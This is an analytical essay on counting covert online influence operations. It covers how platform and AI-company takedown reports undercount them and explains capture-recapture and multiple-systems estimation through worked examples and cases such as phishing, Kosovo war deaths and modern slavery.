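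It is especially hard to tell whether spam is part of an influence operation. During the 2022 protests against China's Covid restrictions, people who searched Chinese-language Twitter for city names found footage of the protests buried under pornography and gambling adverts. At the time, observers could not tell whether this was censorship or ordinary spammers exploiting popular search terms. Years later Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that the Chinese government floods the platform in this way during political unrest, and that it controlled a pool of 5 million to 10 million accounts. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* criticises Bier for making the claim in a reply to a user, without data or an explanation of how X reached the figure.

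If Bier is right, one of the largest influence operations on record was classified as spam for years. Otherwise, adding this executive's guess to any estimate of fake political accounts would introduce several million false positives. Two Six Technologies looks for persistent accounts that share pro-China material while hiding their nature, and finds between 5,000 and 11,000 of them active on X in a year. The bot farm on X had about 200,000 accounts. The upper end of Bier's range is some 900 times the upper end of Two Six's. All three figures are for Chinese fake accounts on X, but they could all be correct because they count different kinds of accounts.

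Investigators can also mistake real people for fake accounts. Many Americans are sincerely worried about electricity prices and data centres, and they probably make up most of the people repeating the Chinese network's talking points. DiResta worries that politicians will turn "200 accounts in a bigger network" into a claim that China manufactured the opposition. A careful publisher has to leave sincere people out, and will sometimes leave out a well-disguised fake as a result.

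### Getting published

Companies can also find an operation, understand it and say little or nothing about it. Linvill and Warren describe the incentives. Disclosure draws the attention of users, advertisers and shareholders to a weakness, and it shows future operators which mistakes to avoid. But companies also like credit for catching propagandists, so they don't always prefer silence.

Meta's August 2026 report is one of the most detailed in the field, but it still describes only some of the networks the company disrupted. Meta says it removed multiple clusters of accounts linked to the Social Design Agency, one of the organisations behind Doppelganger, but it does not say how many and describes only one network as an example. Its finding that every network used AI also applies only to the disrupted networks included in the report. Those it left out may have used less AI, or more.

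Publication also takes time. The campaign against Takaichi began in October 2025, and OpenAI reported it in February 2026. An analyst who counts cases from the last few months will nearly always count too few, and will see a decline that may disappear as later reports come out.

### Monitoring and reporting since 2024

Each of these filters depends on how hard people are looking, and that has changed a great deal in the last few years.

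Meta now publishes threat reports less often. Its index has 19 entries for 2021, when the company issued monthly updates on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, though some of those entries are about hackers. It has six for 2024 and three for 2025. After the report of May 2025, Meta announced in August that it was changing the format, and the next report did not appear until December. The company now publishes twice a year. Each report covers a longer period, so fewer reports need not mean fewer cases, but it has become harder to tell which period a report covers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the threat report of March 2026 as covering the first part of that year, yet one of its main cases is an Iranian network that Meta disrupted in the last quarter of 2025. The report labelled "second half" of 2026 came out in August and mostly covers the first half. Dating Meta's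 cases by report title would therefore put many of them in the wrong half-year.

X has disclosed little about influence operations since Elon Musk bought the company, then called Twitter. Before that, Twitter gave outside researchers data on the networks it removed. Its last release before the sale, in October 2022, covered six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the US midterm elections. Researchers at Stanford and the Atlantic Council's lab published their analysis within a week. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which had no likes. By early 2024, according to Washington Post reporting that DiResta cites, X had largely withdrawn from the arrangements through which companies shared information about influence networks. X resumed general transparency reports that year, as Digiday's *X brings back its transparency report for the first time since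 2021* describes, but these cover enforcement of its rules on illegal, hateful and fraudulent content. DiResta calls the August 2026 announcement X's first public takedown in years.

X's published takedowns almost stopped for several years, then resumed in a single week of 2026. The EEAS and Two Six both found influence operations on the platform throughout 2025, so the gap reflects X's willingness to publish rather than an absence of operations.

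Independent capacity has shrunk as well. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, and then closed. DiResta attributes the closure to political pressure. The Global Engagement Center lost its funding, and the State Department has since dismantled it. More recently, a State Department contractor advertised for researchers to analyse foreign propaganda and map bot networks, so some capacity may return. For now, fewer people outside the companies can follow a network from one platform to another, which the linking step requires.

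Other changes have made operations more likely to reach the public record. OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing reports during the same period, and they can see operators' prompts, which nobody outside the operations could see before. Investigators also have better tools. In its work on terrorist groups, Meta reports that image-recognition software lets investigators identify violating content about ten times as fast. If the teams that investigate influence operations have made similar gains, they will find more operations this year than last even if the total number hasn't changed.

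Operators may be adapting at the same time. Two Six reports that the pro-Russia and pro-China accounts it tracks on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. They post at a slower pace, and more of the pro-Russia accounts go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person who sleeps would. If this is right, software that flags frantic posting now misses more of them, and p has fallen on X for reasons unrelated to budgets. The finding is worth following up, but it comes from a vendor's summary of a longer report and covers only one platform. The method also excludes disposable accounts made to push a single story and deep-cover accounts that discuss only another country's politics and never mention Russia, China or Ukraine. Posting could also have halved because X suspended the most prolific accounts and left the quieter ones, without any operator changing behaviour.

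### Reading the EU's figures for 2025

The best-known statistics on AI in influence operations come from the EEAS report, and its arithmetic is right. The 147 incidents involving AI are 27% of the 540 recorded in 2025, and the increase from 41 is 259%, or a 3.6-fold rise. Two annual figures are too few to tell whether the growth is exponential, as Kaja Kallas called it.

The EEAS warns that the incidents are not a representative sample. It attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China, and it reports that the unattributed 65% show signs of coordination with assets linked to Russian or Chinese networks. Every incident therefore seems to have some connection to Russia or China. Iran, the second most frequent source of covert networks in Meta's records, is not among the attributed actors.

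The EEAS's AI figure counts incidents where operators used AI tools to produce or distribute content, and it depends on what analysts can recognise in published material. It would mostly miss operators who use ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, as in Dark Clark, and would also miss much machine translation and edited text. By contrast, the EEAS says an average viewer can easily spot the AI videos of some prolific Russian operations. Meta found AI in every network it described for the first half of 2026, while the EEAS found it in about a quarter of its incidents for 2025. The difference is partly due to the later date and the larger unit, since a network has many more opportunities to use AI than a single incident does. It is probably also partly because Meta can examine profile photos and automation across an entire network.

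Better recognition of AI can therefore look like growth in its use. Suppose the EEAS was equally good at finding incidents in both years, but analysts became 1.5 times as likely to recognise AI when operators had used it, recognising it, for example, in 40% of the relevant incidents in 2024 and 60% in 2025. The true numbers would then be about 103 (41 ÷ 0.4) and 245 (147 ÷ 0.6), a 2.4-fold increase. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

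| Analysts' chance of recognising AI in 2025, compared with 2024 | Implied growth in AI-assisted incidents |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 times as high | 4.5-fold |
| The same | 3.6-fold |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.4-fold |
| Twice as high | 1.8-fold |
| 3.6 times as high | None |

The top row covers the possibility that analysts will miss a larger share of synthetic voices and images as these improve, in which case the rise in published cases would understate the real rise.

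The bottom row is very unlikely. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so for recognition to account for the entire rise, analysts would have had to recognise at most 28% of AI use in 2024 and nearly all of it a year later. Text is hard to classify with confidence, and a team that missed most AI-written text in 2024 is unlikely to have caught nearly all of it in 2025. The 100% limit also constrains the middle rows. If analysts already recognised at least two-thirds of AI use in 2024, their chance of recognising it could have grown at most 1.5-fold, so the true number of AI-assisted incidents grew at least 2.4-fold.

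That floor holds only if the EEAS did not get better at finding incidents. If new languages, better software or more staff also made its analysts 1.2 times as likely to find any given incident, the 2.4-fold growth falls to 2.0-fold. AI use may itself make incidents easier to find, since identical templates in six languages are easier to spot than six separately written posts. A yearly record of the languages, platforms and staff hours covered by the monitoring would let readers estimate the correction.

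## Estimating a hidden total from two lists

One list is not enough to estimate both the number of operations and the chance of catching them. Adding a second list, compiled by somebody else, sometimes makes this possible, because the overlap between the two gives a rough idea of how much each one misses. Das and Kennedy (2021), in *drpop*, trace the idea to John Graunt in the 1600s and later the French mathematician Laplace. The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen applied it to plaice in 1896, and Frederick Lincoln applied it to American waterfowl in 1930. With fish, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back, and later checks how many in a second catch are marked. Capture-recapture studies of people or organisations use two incomplete lists instead of two catches.

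### From the overlap to the total

Suppose an AI company and a social platform each publish a list of the operations against the same country that they caught in the same year. The company's list (A) has 40 operations, the platform's list (B) has 30, and 12 operations are on both.

If list B is a fair cross-section of all operations, the share of B that also appears on A should be close to the share of all operations that appear on A. That share is 12 out of 30, or 40%. List A's 40 entries are therefore about 40% of the total, which makes the total 100. With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists, m for the number of shared cases and N for the hidden total:

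m / n2 = n1 / N, so N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The lists name 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different operations, so an estimated 42 are on neither. Starting from the other list gives the same total of 100, since B contains 30% of A's cases and 30 is 30% of 100. A larger overlap would mean fewer missing operations. If the lists had shared 24 operations, the estimated total would be 50, with 4 on neither list.

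### Small numbers and the confidence interval

The estimate is very sensitive to m, the smallest of the three counts. If chance had reduced the overlap from 12 to 9, the estimate would have risen by 33. If chance had increased it to 15, the estimate would have fallen by only 20. Because of this asymmetry, the formula runs too high on average when the lists are short. The statistician D. G. Chapman published a correction in 1951:

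N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 / 13 − 1 ≈ 97.

Epidemiologists use this method too. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applies it to cases from two databases. Chapman's formula also gives an estimate when the lists have no entries in common, where Lincoln-Petersen would divide by zero. For lists of 40 and 30 entries, that estimate is 1,270, which is too unreliable to use.

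To show how far chance could have moved the result, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give the usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate:

variance = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)² (m + 2)) ≈ 271.

Its square root, about 16, is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. Going 1.96 standard errors on either side of 97 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129. Doerfler and colleagues prefer an asymmetric interval, which here runs from about 75 to 157. This makes more sense because the total cannot be lower than the 58 operations already seen but has no obvious upper limit.

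A 95% interval means that if the same two teams repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true total. This holds only if the method's assumptions are true, because the interval does not account for the possibility that they are false.

### What the estimate assumes

Račinskij (2020), in *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation*, sets out five conditions. Applied to influence operations, they are:

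- The population is closed, so no operation starts or ends between the two lists.
- Analysts match the lists correctly, so they know exactly which operations are on both.
- Every entry is a genuine operation, and none appears twice on the same list.
- The lists are independent, so being on one does not change an operation's chance of being on the other.
- Every operation has the same chance of being on a given list or, failing that, its chance of being on one list is unrelated to its chance of being on the other.

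Few real populations meet all five. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* meets the closure condition unusually easily, because people who have died cannot leave the population. Matching is more difficult, because strict anonymity rules for one of the paper's databases make the matches hard to check.

Influence operations start and stop, which can make the estimate too high. Suppose 100 are running at any one time, and 25 end and 25 new ones begin between the first list and the second. List A catches 40 of the original 100, but only 30 of those are still running when the second team starts work. If that team catches 30% of the operations running at that point, it finds 30, 9 of which are on list A. The estimate is 40 × 30 / 9, or about 133, which is more than the 100 running at any moment and the 125 that existed over the whole period. Comparing lists that cover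 the same calendar year reduces this problem.

Another remedy is to measure the turnover. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) did this in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, using 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021. The further apart in time two crawls were, the fewer pages they shared. The researchers extended that trend back to a gap of zero to estimate how much two simultaneous crawls would have overlapped, and hence the share of pages that each crawl covers. They estimated coverage at 46% and turnover at 27% a year. But if the crawler kept returning to the same well-connected pages, the overlap would be too high at every gap, and so would the coverage estimate. The method would also be hard to use on takedown reports because it needs repeated samples that start from scratch, and a company that has removed a network won't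 normally list it again unless it comes back.

### Matching errors and false cases

Because publishers name and divide up operations differently, an analyst can easily miss a match. If the analyst in the invented case recognised only 9 of the 12 shared operations, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. Wrongly matching three pairs of unrelated operations would raise m to 15 and cut the estimate to 80. Missed and false matches can cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to.

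Račinskij corrects for matching errors by rechecking a random sample of the records more carefully. Suppose the analyst who found 9 matches rechecks 20 of list A's 40 operations and discovers one missed match and no false ones. Scaling up gives about two missed matches on the whole list, so m becomes 11 and the estimate 109. In Račinskij's simulations of a population of 1,000, with checks on 10% or 20% of one list, the corrected estimate had a standard error roughly two to five times as large as that of an estimate with perfect matching. For lists as short as those in this field, it would be better to recheck every entry.

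A false case usually raises the estimated total. If 4 of the operations found only on list A were really sincere activists, the correct calculation would be 36 × 30 / 12 = 90, so including them adds 10. Duplicates have the same effect. But if both publishers make the same mistake, the estimate is too low. If 2 of the 12 shared operations were false, the correct figure would be 38 × 28 / 10, or about 106, rather than 100.

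### When one list affects the other

Lists are often dependent because the same people feed both. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives the example of hospital staff, who code diagnoses for the national hospital database and are often also responsible for notifying other registers. A case that one doctor records properly is then likely to be on both lists. This positive dependence inflates the overlap, so the estimated total is too low. Negative dependence shrinks the overlap, so the estimate is too high. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* that people who seek medical care may be less likely to be arrested, and that clinics in different areas may share hardly any patients.

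Tip-offs between investigators are the most obvious cause of dependence among takedown lists. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, argue that a case passed from one source to another has been "precaptured" and contains no information about the population's size. They compare counting such cases to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them in the second. Suppose 5 of the 12 shared operations reached list B only through leads from the company behind list A. Without those leads, B would have had 25 operations, 7 of them shared, and the estimate would have been 40 × 25 / 7, or about 143. Removing referred cases is a sensible correction where publishers credit their sources, but it can overcorrect, because the second company might have found some referred cases anyway.

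The odds ratio, θ, measures dependence from any cause. The odds of being on list B are the number of operations on it divided by the number not on it. θ is the odds for operations that are on list A divided by the odds for those that are not. Rearranging that definition gives

hidden cases = θ × (only on A) × (only on B) / (on both) = θ × 28 × 18 / 12 = 42θ.

If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the estimate is the original 42 hidden cases. The table shows how many hidden cases other values of θ would imply for the same two lists.

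| θ | Hidden operations | Total | Chance of being on B if on A | Chance of being on B if not on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 21 | 79 | 30% | 46% |
| 1 | 42 | 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 84 | 142 | 30% | 18% |
| 3 | 126 | 184 | 30% | 12.5% |

Every row reproduces the observed counts of 12, 28 and 18 exactly, so no test of fit can distinguish between them. The lists supply three numbers, but there are four unknowns: the total, the two lists' detection probabilities, and θ. The rows differ in the last column, which depends on the operations that nobody saw. Longer lists would not help. Ten times as many cases in every category would narrow the interval around the estimate to roughly 880 to 1,110, but if θ were 3, the true total would be 1,840.

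Choosing θ = 1 is an identifying assumption, an untestable link between the cases seen and the cases missed. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that no one should publish an estimate without justifying such an assumption from the way the lists were compiled. Their example is civilian deaths in the Kosovo war of 1999. The American Bar Association's refugee interviews recorded 1,528 victims and Human Rights Watch's recorded 685, with 108 in common. If the two lists are independent, the estimated total is about 9,700.

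They have some grounds for assuming this, since the organisations worked in similar places and made no overt effort to include or exclude witnesses who had already spoken to another project. But Human Rights Watch chose regions partly because of reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely to appear on the other list too. A θ of about 1.4 raises the total to about 12,900, and a θ of about 2 raises it to nearly 17,000. The range from 9,700 to 17,000 is wide, but readers can see which assumption leads to each figure.

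Sun and colleagues recommend working with a range of this kind from the start. If an analyst could defend a θ between 1 and 3 for the invented lists, the estimated total would be between 100 and 184, with the range widened somewhat to allow for chance. Knowing only the direction of the dependence is also useful. If leads passed between the two companies are the main influence, θ is above 1 and 100 is probably too low.

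The counts of English drug users in Jones and colleagues show how badly the assumption of independence can fail. In 2009–10, 9,831 problem users of opiates or crack cocaine were on a list of people arrested for possession and 37,888 were on a list of people on probation, with 2,217 on both. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate from these two lists is about 168,000 users, which is impossible because adding a third list, of people in treatment, brings the number of known users to 192,551. The estimate is too low because the overlap is much larger than it would be if the lists were independent. Courts put some of the people arrested for possession on probation, and people who commit one crime are more likely to commit another. Pairing the treatment list with probation gives about 280,000, and pairing it with arrests gives about 342,000. An analyst who had only the arrest and probation lists, which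 name 45,502 people between them, would have had no reason to doubt the estimate of 168,000.

### Easy and hard cases

Two lists can be dependent even if the investigators never speak to each other, because some operations are easier for everyone to find. These operations may post in bulk, reuse old websites or leave prompts in the text they publish. Both lists will then contain many of the same careless operations and few careful ones, and the large overlap will make the lists look more complete than they are.

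Suppose the invented lists were drawn from 25 conspicuous operations and 100 discreet ones. List A includes 80% of the conspicuous operations and list B includes 40%, while each list includes 20% of the discreet ones. Within each group, the lists are independent.

| Group | True number | On A | On B | On both | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspicuous | 25 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 25 |
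| Discreet | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| All together | 125 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

The formula gives the right total for each group but is 20% too low for the two combined. The obvious remedy is to estimate each group separately and add the results. Das and Kennedy's software does a more flexible version of this, assuming only that two lists are independent among cases with the same recorded characteristics, such as patients who live in the same area. But analysts must be able to observe the characteristic that matters. They can record an operation's language or target country, but an operator's carefulness is much harder to grade. Splitting 12 shared cases into several groups also leaves very few in each.

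The error can be large. Paris and colleagues recount that in 1998 two researchers estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines, and warned that their figure was a lower bound because engines tend to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed some pages to be easier to find than others gave an estimate about 2.5 times the original.

Unequal visibility can also make the estimate too high, if one list tends to include the operations the other misses. Worse, some operations may have no chance of being on either list. Suppose another 50 operations, beyond the 100 in the original estimate, ran AI models on their own computers and posted only on a service that neither publisher monitors. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 100. Capture-recapture estimates only the number of operations that the lists could have included, which leaves out these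 50.

Unequal chances of appearing on one list do not bias the estimate if the other list is a random sample. Doerfler and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer survivors in Atlanta, where hospitals' reports of recurring cancer formed one list. For the other, researchers drew 200 patients at random from the registry and reviewed their medical records. Because they chose patients without regard to whether a hospital had reported them, the two lists were independent by design. This approach needs a register of everyone who might be a case, and no such register exists for organisations that might be running influence operations.

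### Counting phishing scams

The closest well-documented parallel is phishing, where criminals set up fake web pages, often in a bank's name, to steal passwords. Like influence operations, phishing campaigns try to avoid detection, and several organisations keep incomplete lists of them. *Fishing for phishes* (Weaver and Collins, 2007) compared two major phishing reports over 80 days.

*Fishing for phishes* counts scams, which are groups of phishing attempts that behaved alike, and netblocks, which are groups of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. It does not count web addresses because phishers disguise and vary them. The two reports included about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the netblocks. So for every 100 scams they included, they missed about 150, while for every 100 netblocks they missed only about 25. The share missed therefore depended heavily on the unit counted, even though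 the reports and the period were the same.

It is hard to say which way dependence would have pushed these figures. Weaver and Collins note that a report may favour certain kinds of phishing. The true coverage is lower than they estimated if both reports favour the same kinds, and higher if each has its own speciality. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* describes a likely source of specialisation in a different pair of lists. Moore, who studies online crime, obtained the lists of two companies that banks pay to remove phishing pages, each with 50 to 100 banks as clients. The gaps were very large, and more than a third of the pages impersonating banks were unknown to the company hired to protect the bank. If companies look hardest for attacks on their own clients, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would, and Lincoln-Petersen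 will overestimate the total.

Matching may also explain part of the difference between the 40% and the 80%. Netblocks can be matched exactly across two reports, but deciding whether two phishing pages belong to the same scam takes judgement. If the grouping wrongly split a scam in two, it could have looked like two scams with one report each, which would raise the estimated total and lower the apparent coverage.

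## Estimating a hidden total from three or more lists

With two lists, an analyst has to assume a value for θ, the strength of the dependence between them, because measuring it would require a count of the cases missing from both lists. With a third list, the analyst can measure θ among some of the cases. This is the main advantage of multiple-systems estimation, or capture-recapture with several lists, usually three or more. The method still requires an untestable assumption, but a weaker one.

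### The table of overlaps

Suppose an AI company (list A), a platform (list B) and a research group (list C) each record operations against the same country in the same year. In this invented case, the lists have 32, 28 and 21 entries and together name 62 different operations. The table sorts the operations by which lists they appear on.

| On A | On B | On C | Symbol | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
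| Yes | No | No | n100 | 20 |
| No | Yes | No | n010 | 15 |
| No | No | Yes | n001 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | No | n110 | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | n101 | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | n011 | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | n111 | 2 |
| No | No | No | n000 | Unknown |

For each of the 21 operations on list C, the analyst knows whether it is also on A or B. Two are on both, 4 are on A only, 5 are on B only, and 10 are on neither. Among these operations, θ is (2 × 10) / (4 × 5) = 1, so being on A makes no difference to the chance of being on B.

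For operations that are not on C, the two-list formula gives

hidden cases = θ × (only on A) × (only on B) / (on both) = θ × 20 × 15 / 6 = 50θ.

This θ depends on the hidden cases, so nobody can measure it. The usual assumption is that it equals the θ among the cases on C. That makes it 1, which gives 50 hidden operations and a total of 112. The two steps combine into one formula:

n000 = (n100 × n010 × n001 × n111) / (n110 × n101 × n011) = (20 × 15 × 10 × 2) / (6 × 4 × 5) = 50.

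The estimate is 50 whichever list the analyst starts from. Starting from A, for example, gives a θ of 1.67 between B and C. Any pair of lists can be dependent, provided the strength of the dependence is the same whether or not a case is on the third list. Statisticians call this the assumption of no highest-order interaction. With only two lists, it means assuming they are independent.

The formula multiplies by the number of cases on all three lists, which is usually the smallest count in the table. One more such case would raise the estimate from 50 to 75, and one fewer would cut it to 25. If there were none, the estimate would be zero. A standard 95% confidence interval for the number of hidden cases runs from about 5 to about 490.

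A missed match raises the estimate when there are two lists, but it can lower the estimate when there are three. If the analyst mistakenly records one of the two operations that appear on all three lists as two cases, one on A and B and another on C, the estimate falls from 50 to 24.

### The log-linear model

With more than three lists, most analysts use the log-linear model, which the statistician Stephen Fienberg applied to this problem in 1972. It expresses every count in the table as the hidden number multiplied by a series of factors.

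In the invented case, the hidden number is 50 and 20 operations are on A only, so the factor for A is 0.4. The factors for B and C are 0.3 and 0.2. If the lists were independent, the number on A and B but not C would be 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6, and the number on A and C but not B would be 50 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4. Both match the table. The number on B and C but not A would be 3, but the table has 5, so that pair needs an extra factor of 1.67. Multiplying these gives the number on all three lists, 50 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 1.67 = 2.

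The model is called log-linear because taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The extra factors for pairs and larger groups of lists are called interactions, and a factor of 1 means no interaction.

The full model for three lists has eight unknowns: the hidden number, three list factors, three pair factors and one factor for all three lists together. The table has only seven counts. Setting the three-way factor to 1 leaves seven unknowns, so the model always fits perfectly. A three-way factor of 2 would fit just as well, but the estimate of the hidden number would be 25.

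Analysts often drop some of the pair factors too. In the invented case, dropping all three means treating the lists as independent, which lowers the estimated total from 112 to about 104. Simpler models give steadier estimates, but biased ones if the dropped factors matter. With many lists, analysts have little choice but to simplify. Six lists have 63 observable patterns, many of them usually empty, so a common compromise is to keep the hidden number, the six list factors and at most the 15 pair factors. Software then scores the possible models on how well they fit, with a penalty for each extra factor. The two usual scores are AIC and BIC, and BIC penalises complexity more heavily.

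### Identical fits, different totals

Choosing the best-scoring model seems like a sensible way to arrive at a total. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that it cannot work by itself. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. The hidden cases are missing data. The lists supply two kinds of information: how many different cases somebody saw, and how those cases are spread over the overlap patterns.
2. As with a single list, the number seen cannot determine the total.
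3. The spread over the patterns describes only the cases that somebody saw. It is informative about the hidden share only if the analyst adds a rule connecting the two, and this rule is the identifying assumption.
4. Analysts can attach different rules to the same description of the observed cases. Their models will fit equally well, and their totals can differ by any amount.
5. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the rule. Support has to come from knowledge of how the lists were compiled, and if no rule is defensible, nobody should publish an estimate.

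The invented table shows the fourth step at work. Each row below reproduces the seven observed counts exactly.

| Assumption | Hidden operations | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ for A and B is the same on and off list C | 50 | 112 |
| B and C are independent among operations that A missed | 30 | 92 |
| B and C are independent overall | 22 | 84 |
| θ for A and B is twice as high off list C as on it | 100 | 162 |

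The second row follows Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, which requires only some of the lists to meet a condition, and only among cases that the remaining lists missed. An analyst who knows that two organisations work separately can defend this assumption more easily than one about every list.

For the Kosovo deaths, two lists give an estimate of about 9,700, with a 95% interval of roughly 8,100 to 11,300. Using all four available lists and assuming no highest-order interaction gives about 16,900, with an interval of 5,300 to 28,600. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the two-list estimate because they have better grounds for its assumption. The assumption of no highest-order interaction among four lists concerns ratios of odds ratios, and it is hard to judge whether it is plausible for a set of war deaths.

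Binette and Steorts (2021), however, in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, cite earlier statisticians who thought this assumption more likely to be approximately right than assumptions that rule out the simpler interactions. It is weaker than independence, so it is easier to satisfy, but few people could tell whether a particular set of lists satisfies it.

The advice not to publish is the most debatable part of the argument. An official who has to set a budget will use some number anyway, and treating the known cases as the total is also an estimate, one that assumes no cases were missed. If analysts can give a plausible range for θ, publishing the corresponding totals seems better than publishing nothing. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues do this themselves for Kosovo. If analysts cannot give such a range, the advice seems right.

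Researchers still publish estimates that rely on the assumption. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, used three lists to estimate that 59,441 people died from the conflict in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, about 26% more than the official count. They allow dependence between lists to vary with people's recorded characteristics, which makes the assumption more plausible. Their 95% interval, 50,708 to 68,173, accounts only for random variation.

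### Counting victims of modern slavery

Modern slavery is probably the best-documented use of this method on a population that others are trying to conceal. In 2014 the UK government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims for the previous year, as part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, started from 2,744 potential victims already known to the authorities. They appeared on six lists, from local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, police forces, government bodies such as the Border Force, the National Crime Agency and the general public.

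Only 252 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list, and 11 were on three or more. Silverman began with a model in which the lists were independent and added pair interactions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AIC. He stopped when the next interaction was not significant at the 5% level. The point estimate was about 11,400. He called the findings tentative because the assumptions were plausible but hard to verify.

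Later he tested how much the answer depended on his choices. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) he merged the police and National Crime Agency lists, which left five lists and 1,024 possible models with pair interactions. Most gave totals close to the original estimate, but a separate group gave much larger ones, and the model with the best BIC score was in that group. None of the ten best models by AIC exceeded 17,000. Two other methods also gave larger totals:

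| Method | Five lists | Four lists, without the general public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All lists independent | 13,400 (12,000 to 15,200) | 10,700 (9,500 to 12,100) |
| Pair interactions added one at a time | 11,300 (9,900 to 13,100) | 11,000 (9,600 to 12,800) |
| Average over many patterns of dependence | 23,000 (10,400 to 33,300) | 11,400 (9,500 to 13,500) |
| Hidden classes of victim | 22,000 (15,100 to 35,200) | 12,000 (10,100 to 14,500) |

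The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The last method assumes that victims fall into several unobserved classes and that the lists are independent within each class. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that such a model can determine a total only with at least twice as many lists as classes, so five lists can support at most two classes. The software allows up to ten, so the result depends partly on assumptions built into the program.

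The four methods agree closely once the general public's list is removed. Reports from the public were not always detailed enough to match reliably with other lists, and removing them takes only 316 people out of the data. This is a good reason to distrust the larger totals, but not a conclusive one, because methods with the same flaw would also agree with one another.

Estimates for other countries were less stable. A Dutch study had 8,234 known victims on six lists. When Silverman merged the two smallest lists, the estimate from adding interactions one at a time rose from about 60,000 to 146,000, even though the data covered the same people. He proposed a method that shrinks weakly supported interactions towards zero and drops them. For the UK's six lists, it gives about 12,300 victims, with a 95% interval of roughly 11,000 to 14,000. He thinks the much larger estimates are almost certainly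 spurious, but he warns against applying his own method blindly.

Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues attacked the use of the method for this purpose in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019). Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues cite them for the point that omitting real interactions can bias an estimate by any amount. Some of the researchers behind the estimates for the UK and the Netherlands replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020), and the critics then answered them. Binette and Steorts note that this argument is old. The statistician Richard Cormack had a very similar exchange with epidemiologists around 1999, and Quetelet stopped using the method for population counts in the 1820s after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions.

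Silverman himself wrote in a 2020 post for the Office for National Statistics, *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK*, that the estimate was "always tentative" and by then several years old.

### Tests on lists of known size

The total number of victims is unknown, so nobody can check these estimates directly. Binette and Steorts used a partial check, treating one list as if it were the whole population. For example, local authorities in the UK recorded 94 cases, 40 of which were also on at least one other list. The researchers left out the remaining 54, estimated the total from how the other lists overlap among the 40, and compared the estimate with 94.

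Eleven lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia were long enough to use. One Dutch list had no overlaps among its cases, so the researchers left it out of their averages. The table compares four methods. Its second column shows the average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale so that an estimate of twice the true value and one of half the true value cancel out.

| Method | Average estimate as a share of the true total | 95% intervals that contained the truth |
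| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-linear model with selected pair interactions | 84% | 90% |
| All lists independent | 75% | 88% |
| Average over many patterns of dependence | 71% | 80% |
| Hidden classes | 59% | 60% |

Every method underestimated the total on average, and a typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. Simply assuming the lists were independent worked about as well as the sophisticated methods. Binette and Steorts call the results highly encouraging, mainly because the log-linear model's intervals contained the true total almost as often as they should. About ten tests are too few to show this with much confidence. A method whose intervals contained the true total only 70% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of being right in nine or ten tests out of ten.

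The researchers acknowledge a deeper limitation. Everyone on the local authorities' list was visible to at least one organisation, so the test leaves out people whom no organisation would ever notice, who matter most for a real estimate. The test also uses very little data, as only 3 of the 40 people in the example were on more than one of the other lists.

The same study found that the UK estimate was also sensitive to small changes in the software settings and the data. The software for the log-linear model adds a pair interaction only if it passes a significance threshold. With the threshold at 0.02, the 95% interval for the UK ran from about 10,000 to 15,000 victims. A very slightly lower threshold widened the interval to between 10,000 and 30,000. Adding or removing a few known victims from the data could have a similar effect.

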